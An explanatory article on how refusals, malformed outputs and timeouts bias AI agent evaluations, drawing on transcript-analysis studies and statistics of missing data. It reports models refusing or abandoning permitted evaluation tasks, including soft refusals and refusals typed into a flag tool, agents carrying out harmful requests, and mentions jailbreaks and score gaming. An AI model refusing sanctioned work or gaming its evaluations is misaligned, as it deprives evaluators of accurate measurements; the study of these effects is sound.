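# How refusals, malformed outputs and timeouts distort evaluations of AI agents

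## Why a run without a usable result can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reads what they return and chooses its next step. People evaluate agents by giving them many tasks and counting how many they finish, in a test of ability, or how many harmful acts they commit, in a test of safety. Companies use the resulting percentages to decide which models to release, and everyone else can use them to decide which models to trust with real work.

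The count is sound only if every run (one attempt by one agent at one task) shows what the evaluation is meant to measure. Many runs do not, because the model declines the task, writes a command that the software cannot read, or runs out of time halfway. Sometimes a server fails before the model has done anything. Runs like these are unresolved, and they are common. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, infrastructure errors account for roughly 27% of trials. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, lists 768 scored runs by eight agents and another 349 that ended in a failed connection to the model, a cancellation, an error or a missing grade. An evaluator has to decide how to handle unresolved runs, and the easy choices bias the result.

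### From instruction to grade

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions and everything else the model receives before it acts. During execution, the model writes a message, which usually contains a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. The tool runs, and its result goes back to the model. This loop repeats until the agent submits its work or hits a limit. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, then scores the outcome.

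An evaluation run depends on two layers of software. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and loop that turn a model into an agent. The harness starts the run, hosts the environment, enforces the limits and passes the outcome to the grader. It also keeps the transcript, a log of the instructions, the model's messages, and the tool calls and their results.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 35 online services and gave agents everyday errands to do in them. In one errand, the user half remembers an album with "future" in its name and wants the agent to find it on the phone, locate it on a streaming service and send the link to a group chat. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in five tool calls. It looked up the chat, found the album in the phone's media and searched the streaming service by title and artist, which returned nothing. It then searched by title alone,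 got the link and posted it. After the agent told the user it had finished, code checked the final state of the simulated services, and language-model judges checked what had changed, what the agent had told the user and whether it had followed its formatting instructions.

A run without a usable result could have stopped at almost any point. The container might have failed to start, or a login might have failed, before the model's first message. Harness faults like these can also occur later in the run.

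A model may refuse a task by declining in words or by stopping on grounds of policy. In a soft refusal, it stops working on the task without declining it, for example by handing the job back to the user. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists refusals among the main quality issues. A provider block looks similar from the outside, but a filter outside the model stops the request or the reply. The refusal detector in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, covers both refusals by the model and provider blocks. It flags any turn that contains text, makes no tool call and matches a list of phrases of apology, inability or policy, and any turn for which the provider returns a content-filter signal. It can miss soft refusals, which may meet neither condition.

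If the model does try to act, the scaffold has to parse its message and turn it into an action. Output is malformed if the parser cannot read it or if it breaks the required format. Sometimes the scaffold is at fault. Yang and colleagues found that Hermes, one of the ready-made scaffolds in their study, dropped identifiers that Gemini 3 models require, which caused rejected turns and empty responses. They fixed this before the reported runs because the defect would otherwise have been counted as a model failure.

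The tool itself may also fail, meaning that something the task requires is missing, broken or out of reach. The streaming search that found nothing was not a tool failure, because the tool worked and the agent had to search again. The grading rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same distinction, and leaves out cases where a model tries to search the web in an evaluation that does not offer web search. Small gaps can matter a good deal. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

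The loop may also hit a limit on time, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), steps or cost. How often this happens varies widely. Yang and colleagues allowed 320 model calls per attempt, and only 94 of 71,280 attempts used them all. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. A run that avoids all these problems can still end without a score if the grader crashes.

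### What the score is meant to measure

Evaluations of agents measure capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity.

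The definition of capability requires that the model tries and that conditions are favourable, and in many unresolved runs one of these requirements was not met. A model that refused did not try, and a model whose container crashed did not have favourable conditions, so a zero in either case is not evidence that the model lacks the skill. Malformed output is harder to classify, because writing a valid tool call is also a skill, though usually not the one being tested.

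A confound is a factor that affects the score but isn't what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats, which can be a challenge in themselves. They also note that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately. This unevenness distorts comparisons, because a confound that takes thirty points off some models and none off others can reverse their ranking, whereas one that takes five points off every model would leave it unchanged.

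Tests of propensity can also mislead, because an agent that seems to avoid an action may be unable to carry it out. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that current tests often mix up propensity with capability, or with refusal mechanisms, when the test situations vary in difficulty.

### One broken run, two opposite errors

Most graders check whether a particular event happened. In a capability test, that event is success, such as code passing its tests or a link appearing in the group chat. In a safety test, it is harm, such as a payment going through or files being deleted. An unresolved run often contains neither, so a grader that can only record "happened" or "did not happen" will record "did not happen" in both cases. This counts as a failure in the capability test, which makes the agent look less able than it is, and as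 a harmless run in the safety test, which makes the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent asked to download a song. The agent reaches a page that demands a paid subscription. It acts safely if it stops to ask the user, and unsafely if it taps the subscribe button. But an agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen or outputs a malformed action also spends no money. Tang and colleagues call this harmlessness brittle, since it may disappear as soon as the model gets better at using the interface. It also appears in real results. One agent that Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested in *SEAM* did harm in only 0.2% of runs, but it reached the step limit in 93%.

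Runs without a usable result can lower an agent's score on a capability test and raise it on a safety test, but both errors make the agent look less risky. For example, an agent that keeps garbling its tool calls looks unskilled in a hacking test and well behaved in a safety test, so it seems to need fewer precautions than it may in fact need. A small fix to the parser could overturn both findings. UK AISI warns of the capability error on its website, noting that bugs can lead evaluators who rely on pass rate alone to underestimate what an agent can do in the real world.

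How evaluators treat runs without a usable result can greatly affect an evaluation's findings. In a hypothetical example, two agents each go through 100 runs of the same safety test.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 10 | 20 |
| Safe action | 20 | 80 |
| Unreadable action | 70 | 0 |
| Harm over all runs | 10% | 20% |
| Harm over resolved runs | 33% | 20% |

Over all runs, A does harm half as often as B. Set the 70 unreadable runs aside, and A has 10 harmful runs out of 30, or 33%, while B stays at 20%. The ranking has flipped, and only the denominator has changed. (Had the test counted finished work instead, the same 70 runs would have been 70 zeros.)

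Neither figure settles which agent is safer. The 10% is calculated by counting every unreadable run as safe, although nobody knows what A was trying to do in those runs. The 33% is a conditional score, calculated over resolved runs only. Using it to estimate how A would behave if all its actions were readable requires a less obvious assumption, that the 70 unreadable runs would have split between harm and safety in the same proportion as the 30 readable ones. That may well be false. Suppose the harmful action takes a single tap, while the safe one requires A to write a question to the user, and A's formatting errors mostly spoil the longer message. Then harm is over-represented among the readable runs and 33% is too high. If the harmful action instead requires a long, complex tool call, harm is under-represented and 33% is too low. With a working format, A might have done harm in anywhere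 from 10 to 80 of its 100 runs. B's 20 falls within that range, so these counts alone cannot show which agent is safer.

### Unresolved for which question?

Whether a run's ending leaves it unresolved depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. A refusal doesn't show whether a model can break into a server, but it does show whether the model will help a criminal do so. Even in a safety test, refusing can be the wrong response. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes 175 cases in which the agent should take no consequential action, but should first carry out the checks that establish why. An agent that declines straight away fails such a case, and that failure is a valid result. The paper excludes infrastructure failures from the score, so they reduce only the coverage, which is the share of all runs that are resolved.

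Whether hitting a limit should count as a failure depends on what is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues note that a tight token budget distorts a test of an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, because it halts agents that might have succeeded. If the test is of a particular model with a particular scaffold and budget, the budget is part of what is being tested, and running out is an ordinary failure. *Accelerate Bench* counts a timeout as the agent's failure. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, discarded runs that timed out and repeated them until one finished cleanly. Its scores therefore reflect the quality of finished work, but not how often an agent fails to finish. An agent that times out may still have completed the task. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the graded runs that had timed out passed.

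Studies also differ in how they treat malformed output, largely because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues score it as a failure, along with refusals, because they reason that the agent could have avoided it. This suits their question of whether a given model in a given scaffold completes the user's task. Zhou and colleagues, who were counting harmful acts, exclude unparseable runs and report them separately.

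METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, warns in its guidance that evaluators may overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as spurious. It also warns that they may underestimate a model if they treat failures that a little more work would have fixed as real limits on its abilities.

A company that plans to use Agent A as it is, with its faulty format, can take the 10% figure more or less at face value. On tasks like these, it should expect about one run in ten to cause harm and about seven in ten to produce nothing usable. The 10% figure is of no use to a developer who is about to fix the format.

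## Finding out why runs failed

Before repairing Agent A's format, a developer needs to check the transcript to confirm that the format was at fault, because this can't be determined from the score. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent evaluation is not credible until someone has analysed its transcripts, and they collect cases in which doing so changed how the results were understood. On some benchmarks, tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug caused one model's performance to be underestimated by 16%.

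Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their example. The agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. They had results from 13 models on its 50 tasks. They looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. From these they wrote a rubric, had two language models apply it to the transcripts, and then checked each task by hand. They found flaws in half of the tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the last eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

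The score is pass^5, the probability that five attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average for the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the average on the flawed tasks was about 1.6%, so dropping them eliminated half of the tasks but almost none of the successes. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half. But 40% is the score on the 25 sound tasks, and nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others.

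Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks could solve the problem in theory, but they doubt that designers can foresee everything an agent will do over thousands of steps.

### Reading a sample, then counting

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure: deciding what the analysis is for, assembling the transcripts, exploring them, sharpening the question, building a scanner, validating it and using the results. A scanner is any automatic check for a pattern in transcripts, from a phrase search to a language model with a rubric. To find out why runs failed, an evaluator explores by reading a sample of transcripts, measuring structural features such as length, and searching for phrases. The evaluator then builds a language-model scanner, checks its labels against human judgments, and labels every failed run.

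In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs when they assemble the transcripts. This suits a study of refusals, but in a study of failures it would hide crashes and runs that never reached a grader.

A random sample of transcripts will contain mainly the most common failures. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding transcripts from runs that came close to a limit, runs with tool errors, tasks on which repeated attempts got different scores, and easy tasks failed by a model that solves harder ones. They also recommend reading some successes, especially suspiciously short ones. Some transcripts are worth reading in full, but for others the beginning and end are enough.

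AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts shows what each of these steps can add. Nine models from two developers, anonymised as A and B, each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In every task, the agent had to find a hidden string, called a flag. It had a Python tool, a command line, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a tool for submitting flags, with no limit on submissions. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. If the agent sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

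The team first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and found two kinds of refusal. In a hard refusal, the model declined outright, as B4 often did. In a soft refusal, which occurred with A1, B2 and B3, the model made a first attempt and then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, told the user what to do, or summed up its progress and made no more tool calls. B2 ended one run by thanking the user for taking part and saying goodbye.

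Most transcripts were between 100 and 800 messages long, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. But about 30% of B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology and refusal, usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness counted each refusal as a wrong flag and let the run continue, so it ended up as long as a run in which the model had kept trying and failed.

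Other obvious checks would have missed B4's refusals, because it made them through a tool. Its tool-call rate, the share of its messages that contain a tool call, was close to 100%, and the refusal detector in *Beyond Success Rate* flags only turns without a tool call. The tool-call rate was more informative about B1, B2 and B3, whose rates were all below 75%. On ten tasks that no model solved, AISI also compared the length of messages with the timing of tool calls. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages as the run went on, and the tool calls tended to stop where the long messages appeared.

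The log of parsing errors was almost empty, so malformed tool calls could not explain the failures. Token counts showed that developer A's reasoning models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. That might have lowered their scores without producing an error message.

The effect of B4's refusals on its score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Suppose a model would solve a certain task in one attempt out of five. Given ten real attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once. If it refuses three of the ten, the chance falls to 79%, and if it refuses all ten, the chance is zero. B4's refusal of 30% of attempts could therefore have little effect on the share of tasks it solved at least once, or it could rule out success on nearly a third of the tasks. AISI feared the second outcome and said that it could not comment on B4's ability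 at tasks the model had not attempted. A share of attempts doesn't show how refusals were spread, so an evaluator should also count the refusals on each task.

### From phrase searches to language models

Searching transcripts for known phrases takes very little effort and can explain the simple failures. AISI found the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. A usage-policy flag appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts, which may mean that the provider blocked requests, either instead of or in addition to the model refusing them.

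Keyword searches can miss refusals because models refuse in many different words. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals. When they read further, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious keywords, and the wording varied from one generation of models to the next.

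A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent words it. AISI gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether the message contained a given statement or an equivalent one, for example that the task could not be solved with the information provided. In transcripts from B1, B2 and B3, between 20% and 60% of messages contained statements typical of soft refusal. Scanning 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the 90 had all run to the token limit.

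AISI had tried scanning whole transcripts and found the results less reliable. Reading message by message has its own drawback, since a model may refuse at first and then do the work. Dubois and colleagues scanned whole transcripts for this reason and sorted them into four classes:

- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task;
- partial refusal, where it shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress;
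- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without declining it;
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

Indirect refusal is close to what AISI calls soft refusal. For explaining a failed run, the whole-transcript label is more useful than message-level labels, because a refusal did not cause the failure if the model resumed the task in its third message. Message-level scans can still show where in the transcript to look.

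Scanners can also fail. In early trials, the scanner built by Dubois and colleagues sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify the scanner's job. They advise asking the scanner for an explanation before its label and for the passages that support the label, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. They also suggest an "other" category for cases the rubric doesn't cover. In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it against the transcript.

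### Checking the scanner against people

People should label a sample of the same transcripts before anyone relies on a scanner's counts. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that they confirm. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the scanner flags. F1 combines the two into one figure between 0 and 1.

Refusals can be classified very accurately. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals in 400 samples, and 99.0% accuracy over all four classes. One researcher supplied the human labels, which they justify by arguing that refusal is fairly objective. The check also showed that their definition of indirect refusal missed cases where models abandoned the task while claiming that it was unsolvable or that the container was broken. The team then rewrote the definition to include these cases. Even a careful definition of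 soft refusal is likely to need another revision.

Scanners are much worse at judging whether the environment was at fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* compared scanners with human judgement on four kinds of flaw, including tool failures and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. The table shows some of its results beside those of Kirgis and colleagues, who compared two model judges with their own manual check of τ-Bench Airline.

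| Flaw | Study | Scanner model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed task | Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Flawed task | Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Guessable answer | *Automated Transcript Analysis* | GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Guessable answer | *Automated Transcript Analysis* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
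| Tool failure | *Automated Transcript Analysis* | GPT-5.4 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | *Automated Transcript Analysis* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Only about one in six of GPT-5.4's tool-failure flags was correct (a precision of 0.16). Commands often fail in agent runs, and whether a failure matters depends on what the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, leaves out Python packages on purpose because setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing packages as a tool failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that they were intended, but it missed most of the true failures elsewhere. An evaluator can supply some of this context in the scanner's prompt, but a person should still confirm every flag that would change a score.

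Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that model judges reintroduce, in the judging, the problems that transcript analysis is supposed to solve. They answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The refusal results support this, but the tool-failure results show that even a scanner that reads transcripts well needs information about how the environment was supposed to work.

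The number of transcripts people need to read depends on the claim they want to make. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of runs, and a reader notices it with probability *s*, the chance of finding no case in *n* transcripts is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. For a fault in 5% of runs and a reader who notices 80% of cases, that chance falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts. For a scanner that detects half of the cases, it falls below 5% at about 120. *Automated Transcript Analysis* recommends these two sample sizes as minimums for ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more.

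Measuring how many cases a scanner misses takes far more reading. It requires about 100 confirmed cases, according to the same paper, which means screening about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains the fault. To reduce the reading, the paper's reviewers sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately and weighted each one by the number it represented. For example, if they read 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts and found one missed case, that case would count as 20. They confirmed only ten tool failures among the 167 transcripts they checked, so although the table gives a recall of 0.74, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. The reviewers had also seen the scanner's output before grading the transcripts themselves, which may have made their grades agree with it more closely.

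AISI acknowledges that its analysis was less thorough. It spot-checked its scanner's output without measuring the error rate, scanned only a subset of transcripts, and had no fixed protocol for the manual reading. It also did not test which problems could be fixed with different prompts, a different scaffold or a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals). The study therefore shows that B4's score was unsound, but not how much higher it should have been.

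### Sorting failures by what would remove them

An agent that stops after forty messages and asks for help may still have the skill to do the task. In its 2024 guidance, METR considers what it would take to fix such a failure. METR wants the score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, because users, people who steal the model, or the developer's own staff might do that work later. Evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then use a separate test set for the final score.

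| Category | Meaning | Example | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying ability; a small fix removes it on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Correct it |
| Real failure | No obvious fix, and unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let it stand, after trying to cure it on the development set |
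| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or work on it in the development set and let the rest stand |

This scheme always counts bugs as spurious failures. METR offers three tests for whether a model's bad habit is spurious too. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train a language model (METR names GPT-4) to identify the mistake with high accuracy. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, evaluators can correct a model's habit of always underestimating how hard its tasks are, but a model that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement, which is a real failure.

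Evaluators can correct a spurious failure in the final test by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching over the failure and letting the agent continue from that point, or counting the run as a success. A rerun shows what the agent does once the obstacle is gone. A patch shows the same for the rest of the run, provided that the evaluator has not given away part of the solution. Counting the run as a success is reasonable if the agent had done everything except the broken step, for instance if it had found the right flag but a crash prevented it from submitting. If B4 refused from the first message, the run gives no evidence that it would have succeeded.

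This much freedom to correct results could be abused, so METR adds two safeguards. First, each run that still counts as a failure needs a written account of what happened, so that a third party can check its category against the transcript. Second, if removing or redoing runs lowers the total score significantly, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. The second rule suits tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may prefer a low score. On a product benchmark, a significantly higher score would be the suspicious result.

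METR calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method, or confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural clusters.

Giving up early can fall into more than one category. METR lists abandoning a task with plenty of budget left as spurious, but dropping a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff, because fixing it may produce an agent that persists with hopeless approaches. One of AISI's soft refusals is even harder to classify. Model A1 wrote in ornate prose that it could not continue because it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. A lay reader can see that it stopped, and the behaviour recurred in one direction, so it seems to pass two of METR's tests. But if the files were missing, the task had a bug, and if there was another way to reach them, finding it may have been the skill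 under test. The scaffold was also already prompting models to continue whenever they made no tool call, so the simplest remedy had failed.

The sensible label for such a run is "stopped early, cause unknown" until someone checks the files and reruns the task with a different prompt. If the agent then solves the task, the failure was spurious. If it uses up the rest of its budget without solving it, a real failure becomes more likely. Kirgis and colleagues say that any causal claim should rest on an experiment or something close to one, and a rerun like this meets that standard. Without such evidence, they recommend comparing how often a label occurs in failed and successful runs. If tool errors are just as common in successful runs, they probably don't explain the failures, but an evaluator who labels only failed runs can't make this comparison.

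### How far to trust the labels

Model judges make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested agents on 356 workplace tasks, many of which contained a temptation or a trap, such as a customer pressing for an unauthorised discount. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, behaved unsafely, or failed before reaching the dangerous point. Two experts also labelled a random sample of 100 runs in which GPT-4o was the agent, and they agreed 94% of the time. The experts put the rate of such failures at 20.7%, while GPT-4.1 put it at 42.4%.

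The judge treated tool errors and login problems as signs of task failure, even when the agent had got past them and reached the dangerous point. It also missed unsafe conduct when an agent carried out a harmful request without saying that it agreed. Both mistakes affect the unsafe rate, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculate it over the runs that reached the dangerous point. The unsafe rate in this sample is 62% by the judge's labels and 90% by the experts' labels. The researchers therefore describe their published unsafe rates as conservative lower bounds, and their failure rates, which range from 35% to 49%, as probably inflated.

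A model's diagnosis of a run also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave eight models 400 short accounts of agent runs to diagnose. Some prompts listed nine possible labels, such as wrong tool, misread observation or no failure. Others asked for a diagnosis in free text, which a program then matched to the same nine labels. Agreement with the reference labels ranged from 69% to 95% across models when the prompt included the list. It fell by 14 to 40 percentage points without the list, to between 54% and 62% for every model.

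Part of that drop may come from the matching, which nobody validated. A single model also generated the accounts and reference labels, and no person checked a sample of them. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is a reason for caution. A list helps a model give the expected answer, but it can also make a poorly understood failure look like a familiar one. Asking for a free-form description before a label would guard against this, as would the "other" category that Dubois and colleagues recommend.

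*AgentAtlas* reports that models asked which step caused a run to fail named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of cases, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. This is probably because some counted from the agent's mistaken action and others from the tool result that revealed it. Anyone recording where runs went wrong has to choose one convention and state it.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough labelling of failures in this literature. The benchmark asks agents to build data pipelines and compares the resulting tables, column by column, with an answer key. In 81 tasks, the agent's tables failed this comparison, with 660 mismatched columns in total. For each mismatch, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 tried to reproduce the answer key exactly by writing alternative database queries. It succeeded for 630 columns, and the successful queries showed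 the assumptions behind the key and where the original agent had departed from them. For the other 30, no interpretation of the task produced the values in the key. A data engineer then reviewed every diagnosis and assigned it a category.

Benchmark errors affected 82.7% of the 81 tasks but caused only 33.0% of the mismatched columns, and many tasks contained both benchmark and agent errors. After Zanoli and colleagues corrected the grading script and removed the 30 columns, the same agent's success rate rose from 22.66% to 32.51%, so most of its failures remained. The number of tasks affected by benchmark errors can therefore be much larger than the number of results those errors changed.

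To test their labels, Zanoli and colleagues had three annotators independently classify 50 of the columns. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 for whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and 0.755 for the choice among 14 detailed categories. Agreement was high, but all three annotators worked from the same written diagnoses, so it shows that the categories are clear, not that the diagnoses are correct. The better evidence for the diagnoses is that 630 of them came with a query that ran and matched the key.

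People who start by examining the tasks agree less. A team at Amazon audited τ-Bench Airline separately from Kirgis and colleagues, and the two teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks. For the other nine, whether an agent's failure counted against it depended on which team had checked the task. Each team judged about half of the tasks to be flawed, so they would have agreed on 25 by chance, and the equivalent kappa is 0.64.

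## Choosing which runs count in the score

Once every failed run has a label, the evaluator has to decide which labels count against the agent, and that depends on what the score is for. Drug regulators face a similar problem when patients stop taking a trial drug. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), researchers define exactly what they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose a trial design or a method of calculation.

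The guideline separates intercurrent events from missing data. An intercurrent event, such as switching to another drug, happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. Patients also switch drugs outside trials, so researchers have to decide how to account for switching in their research question. Data are missing if a meaningful outcome went unrecorded, for instance because the trial ended too soon.

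Refusals and garbled tool calls can leave an agent run unresolved, and they will also happen to users, so they resemble intercurrent events in clinical trials. A crashed grader leaves missing data, because the agent did its work and the evaluator lost the result.

### Matching the rule to the question

Let *S* be the number of successes, *F* the number of real failures and *U* the number of unresolved runs.

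| Question | Treatment of unresolved runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What would a user get? | Count them as failures | S/(S+F+U) |
| What does the agent do when it acts? | Leave them out and report coverage | S/(S+F) |
| What could the model do with the obstacle removed? | Remove the obstacle and rerun; report bounds for any that remain | From S/(S+F+U) to (S+U)/(S+F+U) |

A refusal leaves the user without finished work, so for the user it is a failure. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for every model and prevents models from raising their accuracy by declining difficult questions. But the benchmark also counts errors in the software that serves the model as wrong answers. Users with a more reliable service would not see those errors, so an evaluator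 who wants to predict what users will get should rerun the affected cases or leave them out.

Excluding unresolved runs makes sense when studying behaviour, because an agent that did nothing has not shown a preference. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable replies from its main results. To check whether this matters, it also replaces them with the most common answer to the same item, as part of a comparison of 48 ways to run the analysis. This is a weak check because it doesn't test what would happen if the missing answers differed from the most common one.

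The last question in the table concerns a hypothetical situation, and the European Medicines Agency warns that researchers can imagine many such situations. "The model without refusals" could mean a model retrained not to refuse, a model under a jailbreak, or the same model given a reworded task. These could produce different scores, so the evaluator has to say which obstacle is removed and how.

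In a safety test with *H* harmful, *N* harmless and *U* unresolved runs, the harm rate is H/(H+N) if the evaluator leaves out the unresolved runs. Counting them all as harmless gives the lower bound, H/(H+N+U), and counting them all as harmful gives the upper bound, (H+U)/(H+N+U). The lower bound makes the agent look better, so a cautious safety team looks at the upper bound. By contrast, a cautious buyer of a coding agent looks at the lower bound on success. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, the cautious figure is the upper bound on success. Some evaluators report separate shares of harmful, safe and unresolved runs instead of a single rate.

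### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 55 |
| Real failures | 30 | 15 |
| Unresolved runs | 10 | 30 |
| Score, unresolved runs as failures | 60% | 55% |
| Score, unresolved runs left out | 67% | 79% |
| Bounds | 60–70% | 55–85% |

Model A leads by 5 points if unresolved runs count as failures, but model B leads by 12 if they are excluded. The bounds overlap, so these results can't show which model would have solved more tasks if every run had been resolved. A could have finished anywhere from 15 points ahead (70 against 55) to 25 points behind (60 against 85), a range of 40 points, which is the sum of the two unresolved shares. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) derive the same result for randomised experiments in general in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to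 Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*.

If a share *q* of each model's unresolved runs would have succeeded, A would have 60 + 10*q* successes and B would have 55 + 30*q*, so B is ahead whenever *q* is above 25%. To claim that A is the more capable model, one must therefore argue that fewer than a quarter of the unresolved runs would have succeeded, or that B's would have succeeded much less often than A's. Either could be true if B's unresolved runs were mostly on very hard tasks, and the transcripts may show whether they were.

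### Why unresolved runs are seldom a random sample

The conditional score S/(S+F) is a fair estimate for all the tasks only if the unresolved runs would have succeeded as often as the resolved ones. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, define by what the chance of going missing depends on:

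- **Missing completely at random:** it depends on nothing in the data. An outage that cuts off runs regardless of the task or the agent's progress is an example. Leaving these runs out loses some precision but adds no bias.
- **Missing at random:** it depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic of the task.
- **Missing not at random:** it depends on the unseen outcome, even after allowing for everything on record. Agents that have lost their way tend to run out of time, so the runs that time out may be the ones that were going to fail anyway.

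Data that are "missing at random" can still seriously bias a simple average, but the evaluator can correct for this. Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks on web security and 40 on malware. A model attempts all the web tasks and solves 30. It refuses 30 of the malware tasks and solves 8 of the other 10. Its conditional score is 38/70, or 54%. If the evaluator calculates a rate for each topic and weights it by the topic's share of the tasks, the score is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80%, or 62%. This estimate is sound only if the 10 malware tasks the model attempted are typical of all 40. If the model attempted them because they looked harmless, and harmless-looking tasks are also easier, 62% is too high.

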